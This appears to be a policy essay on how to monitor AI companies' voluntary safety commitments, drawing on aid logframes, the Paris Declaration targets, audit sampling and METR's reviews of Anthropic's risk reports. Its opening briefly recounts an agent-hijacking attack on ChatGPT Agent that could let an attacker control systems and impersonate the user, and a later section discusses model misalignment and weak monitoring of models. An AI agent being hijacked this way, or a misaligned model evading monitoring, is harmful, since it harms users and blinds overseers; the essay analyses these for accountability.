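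CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI staff first thought that an attacker could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a trick for hijacking the AI agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but seems to have found the flaws only after its release. This was good work, but it is partly evidence against the second link for a pledge to test models *before* release.

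There is less independent evidence for these improvements than one might expect from the number of announcements. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for the details, and NIST does the same when it credits CAISI with "concrete security improvements". Readers therefore have to trust the companies' descriptions of their own fixes. OpenAI describes fixes but does not mention delaying any release because of the institutes' findings.

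If a company disagreed with the findings, AISI could not make it act. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ, and that Britain lacks powers to restrict or halt a release. AISI says its testing is meant to inform governments as well as help developers, but informing ministers does little to stop a dangerous release if they have no power over it. The American government may have more informal influence. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6, although a White House official said that the government does not approve releases.

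The last link, from fixing a flaw to preventing harm, has the least evidence. A fix prevents harm only if someone would have exploited the flaw and could not easily have used another model. In mid-2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, and found that they performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A criminal blocked by OpenAI's safeguards might therefore only have to wait a few months for a downloadable model of similar ability. The delay still helps, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems, but much less than preventing the attack would.

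### When success means that nothing happens

The absence of a catastrophe, even over many years, is a very poor indicator of whether a commitment has reduced risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without testing and 0.5% a year with it. Although testing would halve the risk, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% without testing and 95% with it, so ten such years would be very weak evidence that the tests had worked. A record free of catastrophe would have to last about 600 years to be twenty times as likely with testing as without it.

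People who work on preventing other disasters have the same difficulty, and they mostly judge their work by intermediate outcomes. Bangladesh, for instance, built cyclone shelters and trained volunteers to spread warnings along its coast. Monitors can use drills and small storms to check how many households receive a warning and how many people reach a shelter in time, without waiting for a severe cyclone. Severe cyclones also come often enough to test the theory that these measures save lives. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there, while Cyclone Sidr killed about 3,400 in 2007. But it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the warnings and shelters, because the storms themselves differed, mangrove forest absorbed some of Sidr's force, and Bangladesh had become richer.

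Conflict prevention offers much weaker evidence. In the 1990s the United Nations stationed peacekeepers on Macedonia's borders to help stop the wars in Yugoslavia from spreading. They could observe intermediate outcomes, such as whether armed groups were crossing the border. The country stayed at peace while they were there, and fighting broke out in 2001, two years after they left. The mission may have been working, but a war in neighbouring Kosovo in the meantime could also explain the fighting. Observers also couldn't tell from a quiet border whether peacekeepers had deterred an attack or nobody had been planning one.

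AI-assisted hacking is more like the cyclones, since smaller attacks happen all the time and monitors can compare them with what the tests predicted. A pandemic started with a model's help is more like the war in Macedonia. Monitors can measure how much skill and time it takes to defeat a model's biological safeguards, similar to what AISI examined with OpenAI, but they then have to assume that making this harder prevents some attacks. The assumption is plausible because some would-be attackers will lack the skill or give up, but it would fail if attackers moved to a less protected model. Contribution analysis, which tests each link against rival explanations, can strengthen the argument but cannot show whether an attack would otherwise have happened. A monitor with good evidence for the earlier links could report that OpenAI's safeguards became harder to defeat after AISI tested them, but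 not that the tests had prevented a pandemic.

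## Choosing indicators, baselines and targets

A theory of change shows a monitor which links to watch. The monitor must then choose what to measure at each link, find its current value and decide what value would count as success. A complete logframe for a real commitment shows the difficulties most clearly.

At Seoul, the companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This second promise may be the most important in the document, because keeping it could mean giving up a very expensive product.

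### A logframe for the Seoul pledge

The table below applies the pledge to an invented company, with invented figures. The company sells models that contain a lot of dangerous biological knowledge, and it relies on safeguards to keep the risk below its threshold. As in the measles table, the assumptions in each row must hold for the result in the row above to follow. "No honest entry" marks a cell that the monitor could fill only with a guess or a misleading number.

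| Result | Indicator | Baseline | Target | Means of verification | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: severe harm from AI becomes less likely | No honest entry: nobody can observe the yearly chance of a catastrophe | No honest entry | No honest entry | No honest entry | The company does not loosen its thresholds later |
| Outcome: the company stops every model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds | Share of such models that it stopped developing and did not release | No honest entry: it has never identified one | 100%, with no end date | No honest entry for the risk itself; an auditor can check only whether the company acted on its own judgement | Competitors do not release equally dangerous models |
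| Outcome (proxy): the safeguards on released models are hard to defeat | Hours that outside experts need to get past them | 10 hours in 2026 | 100 hours by December 2027 | A report by the outside testers | Attackers are no more capable than the testers and have no easier model to use |
| Output: the company compares each model with its thresholds | Share of the required comparisons that it completed and signed on time | 3 of 12 in 2026 | All of them from January 2027 | An auditor checks the signed records against training logs and release dates | The tests reveal what the model can do, and executives act on the results |

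The output row is the easiest to fill because the company produces the records itself and an auditor can check their dates. The indicator counts comparisons because running a test doesn't help fulfil the pledge unless someone then checks whether the model has crossed a threshold. Some comparisons must happen during training, since the company promised not to *develop* such a model as well as not to release it.

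The first outcome row is the pledge itself. It has no baseline because the company has never concluded that a model was too dangerous to fix, so it has stopped zero models out of zero. Entering 100% because the company has never broken its word would make an untested promise look like a perfect record.

The means of verification is a worse problem, because the pledge concerns the risk that remains after safeguards and there is no accepted way to measure that risk. An auditor can confirm that the company stopped the models it judged too dangerous, but a company that judged every model safe enough would also pass the audit.

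The row on safeguards uses a proxy, an indicator that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Its baseline needs care because the result depends on the testers as well as the safeguards. If the testers had better tools in 2027, they might defeat the 2026 safeguards in five hours instead of ten. A company that had doubled the strength of its safeguards would then seem to have made no progress, because the new version would also take ten hours to defeat. The company should therefore keep a working copy of the 2026 version so that the testers can attack both versions with the same tools.

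The monitor could enter zero catastrophes as both the baseline and the target in the top row, but years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that the pledge is working.

Aid projects have often filled the top row with figures that had little to do with the projects' own work. In *Logical Frameworks* (2000), a critical review of the method, development researcher Des Gasper describes an American-funded project to improve workforce planning in Jamaica. Its top-level indicator was a fall in national unemployment, which many stronger forces also affect. Gasper suggests comparing the job records of people the project dealt with to those of similar people it did not. The equivalent mistake for the Seoul pledge would be to use the worldwide number of AI incidents, which could rise or fall regardless of what this one company did.

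Sometimes a monitor can safely leave the impact unmeasured. If trials in one district have shown that giving women iodine prevents disability and death in children, a programme in a similar district only needs to show that women received the iodine. Gasper takes this example from a medical article, which adds that the programme's effect on deaths would be nearly impossible to separate from other influences. AI companies cannot use this argument yet, because no trial has shown that stopping models at a particular threshold prevents deaths. Even perfect evidence for the lower rows would therefore leave the top row uncertain.

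### The Paris Declaration's thirteen targets

The Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness is the best-documented attempt by governments to set measurable targets for their own promises. In 2005, more than 100 donors and developing countries agreed that aid had become too hard for recipient countries to manage. Ministries had to host many separate donor visits, and donors bypassed national budgets and ran projects through their own offices. The signatories promised to change this and set targets for 2010.

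The OECD surveyed progress on the Paris Declaration's aid commitments in 2006, 2008 and 2011. *Aid Effectiveness 2005-10* (OECD, 2011) reports that the signatories met one of 13 targets. The OECD set no target for two other indicators because too few countries had data for a meaningful analysis. This is a good precedent for leaving a target blank in an AI safety monitoring framework when there is too little data to set one.

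The target donors met was for technical co-operation, which is mostly advice and training. They wanted at least 50% of it to go through programmes that they coordinated with each other and with the recipient's plans. In the 32 countries that took part in both the first and last surveys, the share rose from 49% to 51%. It was 57% across all 78 countries in the last survey.

One of the missed targets concerned the separate units that donors set up to run their projects. These units can weaken the ministries that would otherwise do the work, and they distort government staffing and pay. Donors promised to cut the number of units by two-thirds, from 1,696 to 565 in the same 32 countries. By 2010 they had cut it to 1,158, and the OECD recorded the target as "not met".

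A simple formula gives a fuller picture:

share of distance covered = (actual − baseline) ÷ (target − baseline)

For the project units, this is (1,158 − 1,696) ÷ (565 − 1,696) = −538 ÷ −1,131, or 48%. The minus signs cancel, so the formula also works for indicators that are supposed to fall. The table adds a third indicator, the share of donor visits that two or more donors made jointly.

| Indicator, in the same 32 countries | 2005 | 2010 | Target | Share of distance covered | Official result |
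|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical co-operation that donors coordinated | 49% | 51% | 50% | 200% | Met |
| Separate project units | 1,696 | 1,158 | 565 | 48% | Not met |
| Donor visits made jointly | 20% | 22% | 40% | 10% | Not met |

Technical co-operation and joint visits both improved by two percentage points. Technical co-operation met its target and joint visits did not, only because the target for technical co-operation was one point above its starting level and the target for joint visits was twenty points above. Donors closed almost a third of their project units and still missed their target.

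The pass/fail result also does not show a decline. Donors had coordinated about 60% of technical co-operation in these countries by 2007, but they lost most of their progress over the next three years and still met the target.

The formula produces absurd figures when the target is very close to the baseline, as the 200% shows. It also treats every step as equally hard, although donors presumably closed the easiest units first. It is therefore best to publish the baseline, result and target next to the percentage.

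Some promises should be pass or fail. Suppose the invented company finds two models that it cannot make safe, stops one and releases the other. It has broken its pledge and a dangerous model is on the market, so it would be silly to score it as halfway to its target. Partial credit makes more sense for the hours needed to defeat its safeguards, because every extra hour probably helps a little. If the testers needed 40 hours in December 2027, the company would have missed its 100-hour target but covered (40 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 33%, of the distance from its 10-hour baseline.

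### How easy targets arise

The signatories of the Paris Declaration agreed on their targets in 2005, a year before the survey that established the baselines. When they chose a target of 50% for coordinated technical co-operation, they probably didn't know it was already at 49%. They needn't have been cynical to set a target so close to the baseline, since half is a natural choice when the starting point is unknown.

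The target for project units didn't have this weakness, because donors promised to cut the number of units by two-thirds, whatever the baseline turned out to be. A relative target like this cannot already be nearly met when people agree to it.

AI companies often know their own baselines when nobody else does. The logframe's target of 100 hours, against a baseline of 10, would look ambitious but require very little of a company that had already built safeguards lasting 90 hours in private tests. Outside testers should therefore measure the baseline before anyone sets the target, and include safeguards that the company has built but not released.

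A change in who is counted can also make a target look closer or further away. One of the Paris targets was for 75% of countries to have a sound national development strategy. In 2010, 37% of all the countries surveyed had one, compared with 52% of the 32 countries that had been in the survey from the start. When Nicaragua and Yemen dropped out, the OECD recalculated some of the baselines and targets without them. The Seoul commitments have grown from sixteen signatories to twenty, so a monitor should report results for the original sixteen as well as for the whole group.

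### What the Paris indicators missed

The OECD calls its survey's indicators proxies that do not capture everything the signatories promised, and warns that countries may have interpreted some definitions differently from one survey to the next. In some countries, the officials running the 2011 survey also seem to have been more willing to insist on accurate reports from donors. Stricter counting could make donors look worse even if their behaviour had not changed.

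Donors met the technical co-operation target, but the OECD found that their help with building skills and institutions was often still based more on what donors had to offer than on what recipient countries needed. The indicator was a proxy that covered only how donors organised the help, so it could not show whether the help was any good.

The OECD also saw a risk that people would follow the indicators too rigidly, concentrating on the targets at the expense of new ideas and a country's real needs. Its survey was meant to establish whether the signatories had kept their commitments. It did not examine in any detail why progress had been fast or slow, or whether the commitments mattered for development, so even meeting all 13 targets would not have shown whether keeping the commitments did any good.

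*It's Complicated*, an opinion piece that the American think tank Brookings published on the day the results came out, argues that the failures occurred because the declaration was a bureaucratic solution to a largely political problem. Few heads of aid agencies had enough political support at home to keep their promises, and many recipient governments were too weak to lead the process as the plan required. Something similar could happen with AI if a company's safety staff make a promise that its investors do not support.

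Brookings still defends the use of targets. It argues that discussions of aid quality were vague before the targets existed, and that without them nobody would have known how far short the signatories had fallen. It adds that even complaints that an indicator measured the wrong thing improved the debate. This seems right, but only because the OECD published the underlying numbers. If the OECD had published only "1 out of 13", readers would have learned that donors failed, but not that 538 project units had closed.

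### Thirty questions about the White House pledges

For AI companies, the nearest equivalent to the Paris survey is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple signed the following year. The paper turned these commitments into 30 yes/no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them.

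The wording of the commitments made this hard. In one, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. The researchers split this sentence into four indicators. A company got a point for the first if it publicly identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got the point.

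Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, producing 480 pairs of scores. They agreed on 363 of them, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The two disagreed this often even though they had studied the promises closely and the team had turned them into yes/no questions. The researchers attribute the disagreements partly to vague commitments and partly to how much the companies' documents varied in detail.

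The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

The paper's summary gives the last figure as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which is listed among the companies that scored zero but has full marks in the detailed table. The overall average is about 53% either way.

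The choice of indicators has a larger effect. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for people who report flaws have only two, so a company can raise its score more by writing thorough reports than by offering those rewards. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would be 49%. Either weighting is valid, but a monitor should choose the weights before seeing the scores.

### Why "no public evidence" scored zero

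Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero on an indicator if they could not find a public document from the company itself, from before the end of 2024, showing that it had done what the indicator required. They did not use leaks or journalism. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so they acknowledge that a company could have kept its promise and still scored zero. They thought the rule was reasonable because the companies had made their promises publicly and had spoken in favour of transparency. The rule also let each company control its own score by deciding what to publish.

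This is a good way to measure how much companies disclose but a poor way to measure what they do. A company that guards its model weights extremely well but never discusses it gets the same zero as one that leaves them on an unprotected server. Companies also have a decent reason to keep quiet, since details of their security could help a thief. The 17% therefore does not mean that companies had done only 17% of what they promised on security, but it is not reassuring either. For each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

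Some of the points were too generous, so the scores can't be treated as a minimum, even though companies may have done more than they published evidence for. Companies scored 92% on average for marking audio and images as AI-generated, partly because those without models that generate audio or images got the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

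A monitor could avoid much of this confusion by allowing four answers: yes, no, no evidence and not applicable. The Open Government Partnership already lets its reviewers answer "no evidence available" when they rate completion. In an AI scorecard, "no evidence" answers would show the monitor which documents to ask for next, whereas a zero looks like a finding about the company and gives the monitor less reason to keep looking.

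The study also lacks a baseline. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The researchers think the more likely reason is that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, not that it had more time to act, since both groups had at least 15 months before the evidence closed. If so, many of the points are for things the companies would have done anyway. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether it had changed what they did.

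The evidence behind these scores is almost two years old, and companies have since released new models and rewritten their policies. The scores are still a useful baseline for anyone who repeats the exercise with the same 30 indicators, but they are too old for ranking companies in late 2026.

### Whether the logframe is the right format

Many people who have used logframes dislike them. *The use and abuse of the logical framework approach* (Bakewell and Garbutt, 2005), a review for Sweden's aid agency, describes the method as universally known but "far from universally liked". Gasper has made perhaps the most thorough case against it, and several of his criticisms apply to the table for the Seoul pledge.

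The first is that the table includes only what the planners intended. Like the earlier table for a public testing institute, it has no row for harm that the measure might cause. For example, if the company stopped a model, its customers might move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, but the table covers this only as an assumption that competitors will act responsibly. Gasper calls this tunnel vision, where an instruction to look at certain effects becomes an instruction to look only at them.

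The table also reduces everything to a single chain of causes, although in practice one activity can serve several purposes and later results can affect earlier ones. Planners who want to reach a distant goal in three or four rows often squeeze several steps into one, which USAID staff called "jamming". The Seoul table does this between its outcomes and its impact, where a single cell about competitors covers most of the many steps between a company stopping a model and the world becoming safer.

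Gasper thinks the assumptions column may be the most important, yet it comes last. People reach it tired of thinking about indicators and have often filled it with phrases like "proper implementation". Some agencies have tried to fix this by merging the two middle columns, and Gasper suggests putting the assumptions first.

Gasper also complains that people confuse indicators with targets. An indicator can be useful without anyone promising a particular value. He describes a Japanese bank in America whose American vice-presidents wanted targets. Their Japanese president preferred to teach them a philosophy of banking and let them make their own decisions, since they knew more about each case. Gasper argues that targets are least suitable when the work is unpredictable and the people doing it are capable and trusted.

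Outsiders monitor AI companies because they lack enough grounds for trust, so they cannot give up targets, even though AI safety work is unpredictable and the people doing it are capable. A reasonable compromise is to set firm targets for things the company controls, such as signing its comparisons on time, and to use a range instead of a single number for the hours needed to defeat a safeguard. A German aid planner whom Gasper cites proposed "target corridors" of this kind.

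Gasper's best-known complaint is about "lock-frame", in which people fill in the boxes and never change them. The German agency GTZ held workshops where everyone affected was supposed to agree on the problem before anyone filled in the table. But its staff came to treat the resulting tables as beyond question. They seldom rethought a plan because they were afraid to admit mistakes and did not want the work of getting new approvals. GTZ relaunched the method in 1996–7 as one tool among many.

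He also objects to how donors used their power. A Jamaican participant remembered the quiet rage of people a donor had herded into a hall to fill in a table as a condition of funding. Some charities kept one set of goals for themselves and others for their funders. This criticism has less force for AI companies, which mostly write their own commitments and can refuse to fill in anyone else's table. The greater danger is that a company will write a logframe that makes it look good.

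The logframe's defenders mostly reply that people have misused it. Solem, who reviewed the method for USAID in 1987, thought the tool was good and that the problems came from its users. MacArthur argued that critics were blaming it for lacking things it was never meant to have. Two British officials who recommended it to their ministry in 1986 thought using it was better than having nothing, given how vague most plans were.

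Gasper has a clever answer to the first of these replies. If a tool works only when people have plenty of skill, time and motivation, then the existence of such people is an assumption in any plan to introduce it. Where they do not exist, the plan fails, and more training will not always solve this. He accepts that something is better than nothing, provided it is good and people use it sensibly.

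INTRAC, a research and training centre for charities, also defends the logframe. It says many of its staff remember how much the logframe changed their work when it first arrived, because they had to think through how a project would bring about change. INTRAC suggests that arguments over the logframe are so fierce because aid workers seldom get to choose whether to use it. On a blog run by Oxfam, one practitioner defends the assumptions column. The writer argues that a good logframe explains why each step is likely to lead to the next, and that people should question those reasons as often as they check the results. With bad logframes, the writer says, people list some assumptions and then forget them.

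The logframe seems worth using for AI commitments as a summary of a fuller theory of change. Trying to fill in the Seoul table takes an afternoon and shows that the most important cells can't be filled in honestly. Gasper thinks the chain from activities to goals is the valuable part of a logframe, and that measurement is secondary and more dangerous. He considers the table adequate for planning and monitoring small, straightforward projects but not for evaluating complex ones.

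Updating the table also needs more care with AI companies than it did in aid. The monitor should change an indicator when a new kind of model makes it useless, but keep every earlier version with its date. Otherwise a company that had covered 33% of the distance to a target could replace the target without anyone being able to tell.

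## Getting evidence from someone other than the party being monitored

Almost every figure in the Seoul logframe comes from the company, which signs the comparisons, keeps the training logs and knows which models it considered releasing. A monitor who copies the company's figures into the table learns only what the company is willing to report.

### Five ways to find out

Suppose the invented company from the logframe reports that it completed all twelve of its threshold comparisons on time in 2027. A monitor could check this in at least five ways, listed here from the least independent to the most:

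| Means of verification | What the monitor does | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Asks the company | A few emails | Whatever the company leaves out or gets wrong |
| Published documents | Reads its model cards and risk reports | Days of reading | Whatever the company chose not to publish |
| Interviews | Questions the staff who ran the tests, one at a time | Weeks, including staff time | What staff do not know, have forgotten or are afraid to mention |
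| Inspection of records | Compares the signed originals with training logs and release dates | Weeks or months, plus security arrangements | Decisions nobody recorded, and records somebody wrote afterwards |
| Fresh measurement | Tests the models without using the company's results | Months of expert work, computing power and access to the models | Dangers the testers fail to bring out, and what the company did in the past |

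Published documents are slightly better than a private answer because employees, competitors and courts can read them, which makes a false statement riskier. Interviews are better still, even though the company pays the people being interviewed, because several people questioned separately will struggle to give consistent false accounts. Interviewees can also tell the monitor which documents to ask for. Reviewers often combine these methods. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. A pilot in early 2026 came closer to fresh measurement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the four companies.

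The most independent evidence is not always the most useful. The monitor needs records to establish whether an executive signed a comparison in March 2027, because a test in 2028 cannot show that. Judging whether the safeguards would stop an attacker requires new measurements, since even a perfect set of signed records is little help.

### What companies write when someone asks

The easiest method is to ask the companies themselves. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the AI Election Accord, a pledge from that February's Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive AI content in elections. Some of them had also signed the White House commitments. The Brennan Center asked each company to state in writing, within about a month, the specific actions it had taken, preferably commitment by commitment.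 It planned to use these replies and earlier company statements to judge whether the companies had kept their promises.

Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon twelve days after the deadline. The reply described "state-of-the-art red teaming", listed the eight dimensions of the company's approach to responsible AI and named several industry bodies it belonged to. It did not follow the numbered commitments or mention elections. Arm, which designs chips, sent one paragraph about its work on standards for tracing where digital content comes from. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, answered on the same day by pointing to an update it had already published.

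Google was more thorough and went through the White House commitments by number. One of them was to share information about safety risks with governments and other companies. Google's evidence that it had kept this commitment included its signing of the Seoul commitments, which were themselves promises about future conduct.

These replies may all be true, but the Brennan Center asked what each company had done, and a company can answer that question at length without mentioning what it failed to do. Neither Amazon nor Arm admitted to any shortfall. An outsider could check a few of the claims, such as Amazon's statement that its image generator adds an invisible watermark, but not the statement "we continue to invest in AI safety".

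Self-report is still worth collecting because it is inexpensive and commits the company to an account that an inspector can later compare with the records. It works better with narrower questions. "Which models did you release in 2024, and who outside the company tested each one before release?" would have produced a list of names and dates, so a company that wanted to mislead the Brennan Center would have had to give specific false answers.

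### How aid donors check before they pay

Aid donors that pay for results have a strong reason to check recipients' reports against other evidence, since every exaggeration costs them money. Gavi, the vaccine fund, learned this when it paid countries for reported vaccinations that did not show up in surveys.

The World Bank has made loans on this basis since 2012 under the name Program-for-Results. An ordinary project loan covers expenses such as salaries and cement. Under Program-for-Results, the Bank releases money when the borrowing government achieves agreed results, called disbursement-linked indicators. Before the programme starts, the two sides write a verification protocol for each indicator that defines the result, names the data source and specifies who will check the result and how.

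The government then reports its result, and an independent verification agent checks it. The agent may be a private firm, a university or the country's own audit office. An audit office can do this even though it belongs to the same state as the health ministry, mainly because it does not answer to the ministry it is checking.

Here is how this might work for the measles programme, with invented figures. The Bank agrees to pay $1 million for every five percentage points by which vaccination rises above its baseline of 55%. The ministry reports 75%, which would earn it $4 million. The agent checks vaccination cards in a random sample of villages and finds 68%. That is thirteen points above the baseline, or two full steps, so the Bank pays $2 million without anyone having to decide whether the ministry lied or miscounted.

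The protocol matters because people argue differently once they know the result. For example, the ministry and the Bank must decide whether a child counts as vaccinated if the mother has lost the vaccination card but remembers the injection. They can settle this fairly easily before the survey, but afterwards they both know how much money depends on the answer. An AI company and its auditor would have similar arguments over whether an unsigned email from a senior executive counts as a signed decision.

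Health schemes that pay clinics for each service they provide often check in layers. A verifier first visits the clinic and counts the entries in its register against its invoice. This catches padding and bad arithmetic, but it misses an invented patient who appears in both. People from a local organisation therefore take a random sample of names and look for the patients at home. Finally, a separate agency repeats some of the first verifier's work, in case that person was careless or too friendly with the clinic. (Whether such payments improve anybody's health is another matter.)

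The layers of verification can also fail. Turcotte-Tremblay and colleagues (2017) found that some investigators making the home visits in Burkina Faso falsified their data, and that the visits could breach patients' confidentiality. In Benin, Antony, Bertone and Barthes (2017) found that verification was complex, costly and slow. It left staff with less time to discuss the results with clinics, and it delayed bonuses so much that it broke the link between effort and reward.

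An auditor of an AI company could use the same layers. The auditor would first count the company's signed comparisons against a list of its models. For some of the comparisons, the auditor would then find the people who ran the tests and the test logs. A second auditor would repeat part of this work without seeing the first one's conclusions.

### How many records to check

Checking everything is expensive, so verifiers usually take a sample. Sampling works much less well for checking AI companies than for checking clinics. The numbers here are illustrative.

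Suppose a company has recorded 40 safety decisions in a year and four of the records are false. An auditor picks ten at random, leaving 30 unchecked. The first false record has a 30 in 40 chance of being among the unchecked ones. If it is, the second has a 29 in 39 chance, and so on:

chance of missing all four = 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

The auditor therefore has a 70% chance of catching at least one false record. The next table shows how this chance changes with the sample size and the number of false records.

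| Records checked, out of 40 | Chance of catching at least one if four are false | Chance if one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 75% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

Checking a sample of records will usually reveal habitual false recording, but it can easily miss a single lie. A health scheme can mostly tolerate this because one invented vaccination does little harm. Clinics also have far more records to sample than AI safety monitoring would. If a tenth of a clinic's 4,000 vaccination records are false, an auditor who checks 30 has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If a tenth of 40 records are false, the auditor has to check 21 to have the same chance.

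An auditor should check the records for every major release. If a company makes four a year and one of the records is false, checking one at random has only a 25% chance of catching it, and the false record may be the one for the most dangerous model. Checking all four is practical because there are so few. Sampling is better suited to things a company does hundreds of times, such as responding to misuse reports.

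The percentages assume that the auditor recognises every false record it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the 70% drops to 42%. The percentages also assume that the list is complete. If the company leaves its worst decision off the list, no sample will find it, however large. The auditor therefore needs a second list that the company did not prepare for the audit, perhaps drawn from release announcements or computing cluster logs. The auditor should also choose the sample, and reveal it only after the company has handed over the full list.

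### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much difference the type of evidence can make. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework requires the company to publish these reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers several threats, including misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument on misalignment consists of eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Claude also reviewed the risk assessment, but it is not a very independent reviewer because Anthropic trained it.

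Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. For this review, which they called "relatively lightweight", they relied solely on the internal version of the report and did not inspect the logs or test the models. In the ranking above, their evidence counts as a company document, although one that outsiders could not see.

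Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk from its models was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. The finding is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

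The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Reading these examples was enough for Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who had read everything published would probably have overestimated it.

Anthropic had kept its promise to publish a risk report, and a monitor who recorded only that would have missed all of this.

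METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found a clear mistake in Anthropic's evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, partly on the basis of a survey of how people used them. It had counted a missing answer in the survey as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and judged that the results were little evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if the report had been the only evidence. Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions for the review, so the reviewers had much more information than the public did.

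METR got much deeper access in the autumn. Anthropic now gives six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR published the first results on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The second finding is more useful for monitoring commitments, because thresholds determine which of a company's promises apply.

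### Confidential evidence and public findings

Anthropic has reasonable grounds for keeping some of this evidence secret. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their reasoning and conclusions.

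Readers then need to know what the company removed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. The November terms included one important improvement: METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR then published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about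 evidence they cannot see.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders should have to rely on evaluators' honesty, but as little as possible on their scientific judgement. Cotra, who works with METR, also thinks publishing the evidence makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. If evaluators published only a verdict, nobody could easily tell a thorough investigation from a lazy one.

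How much evidence the public needs to see depends on the claim being checked. An auditor who reports that "the company completed eleven of twelve comparisons on time, and we saw all eleven originals" can leave out their contents. Readers have to trust the auditor's honesty but rely very little on its judgement, because another competent auditor with the same files would get the same number. But two competent evaluators could read the same files and disagree about whether "catastrophic risk was low", so for that claim the public needs either more of the evidence or a second evaluator who has seen it and reached a conclusion separately.

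A company can also prove that it has not changed a secret document. It runs the document through a standard formula that produces a short code, called a hash, and publishes the code on the day of the decision. If anyone later alters even a comma, the code will no longer match. An auditor who receives a safety case in July can then confirm that it is the one the company had in March, but not that its contents are true.

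### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Pollution audits offer some of the best evidence that it matters who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which a randomly chosen group of factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for being accurate.

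Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was about 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers introduced several changes together, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. But it is fairly clear that a profession can produce wrong results for years when its customers prefer them.

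Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But it chose its own evaluators, which also include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

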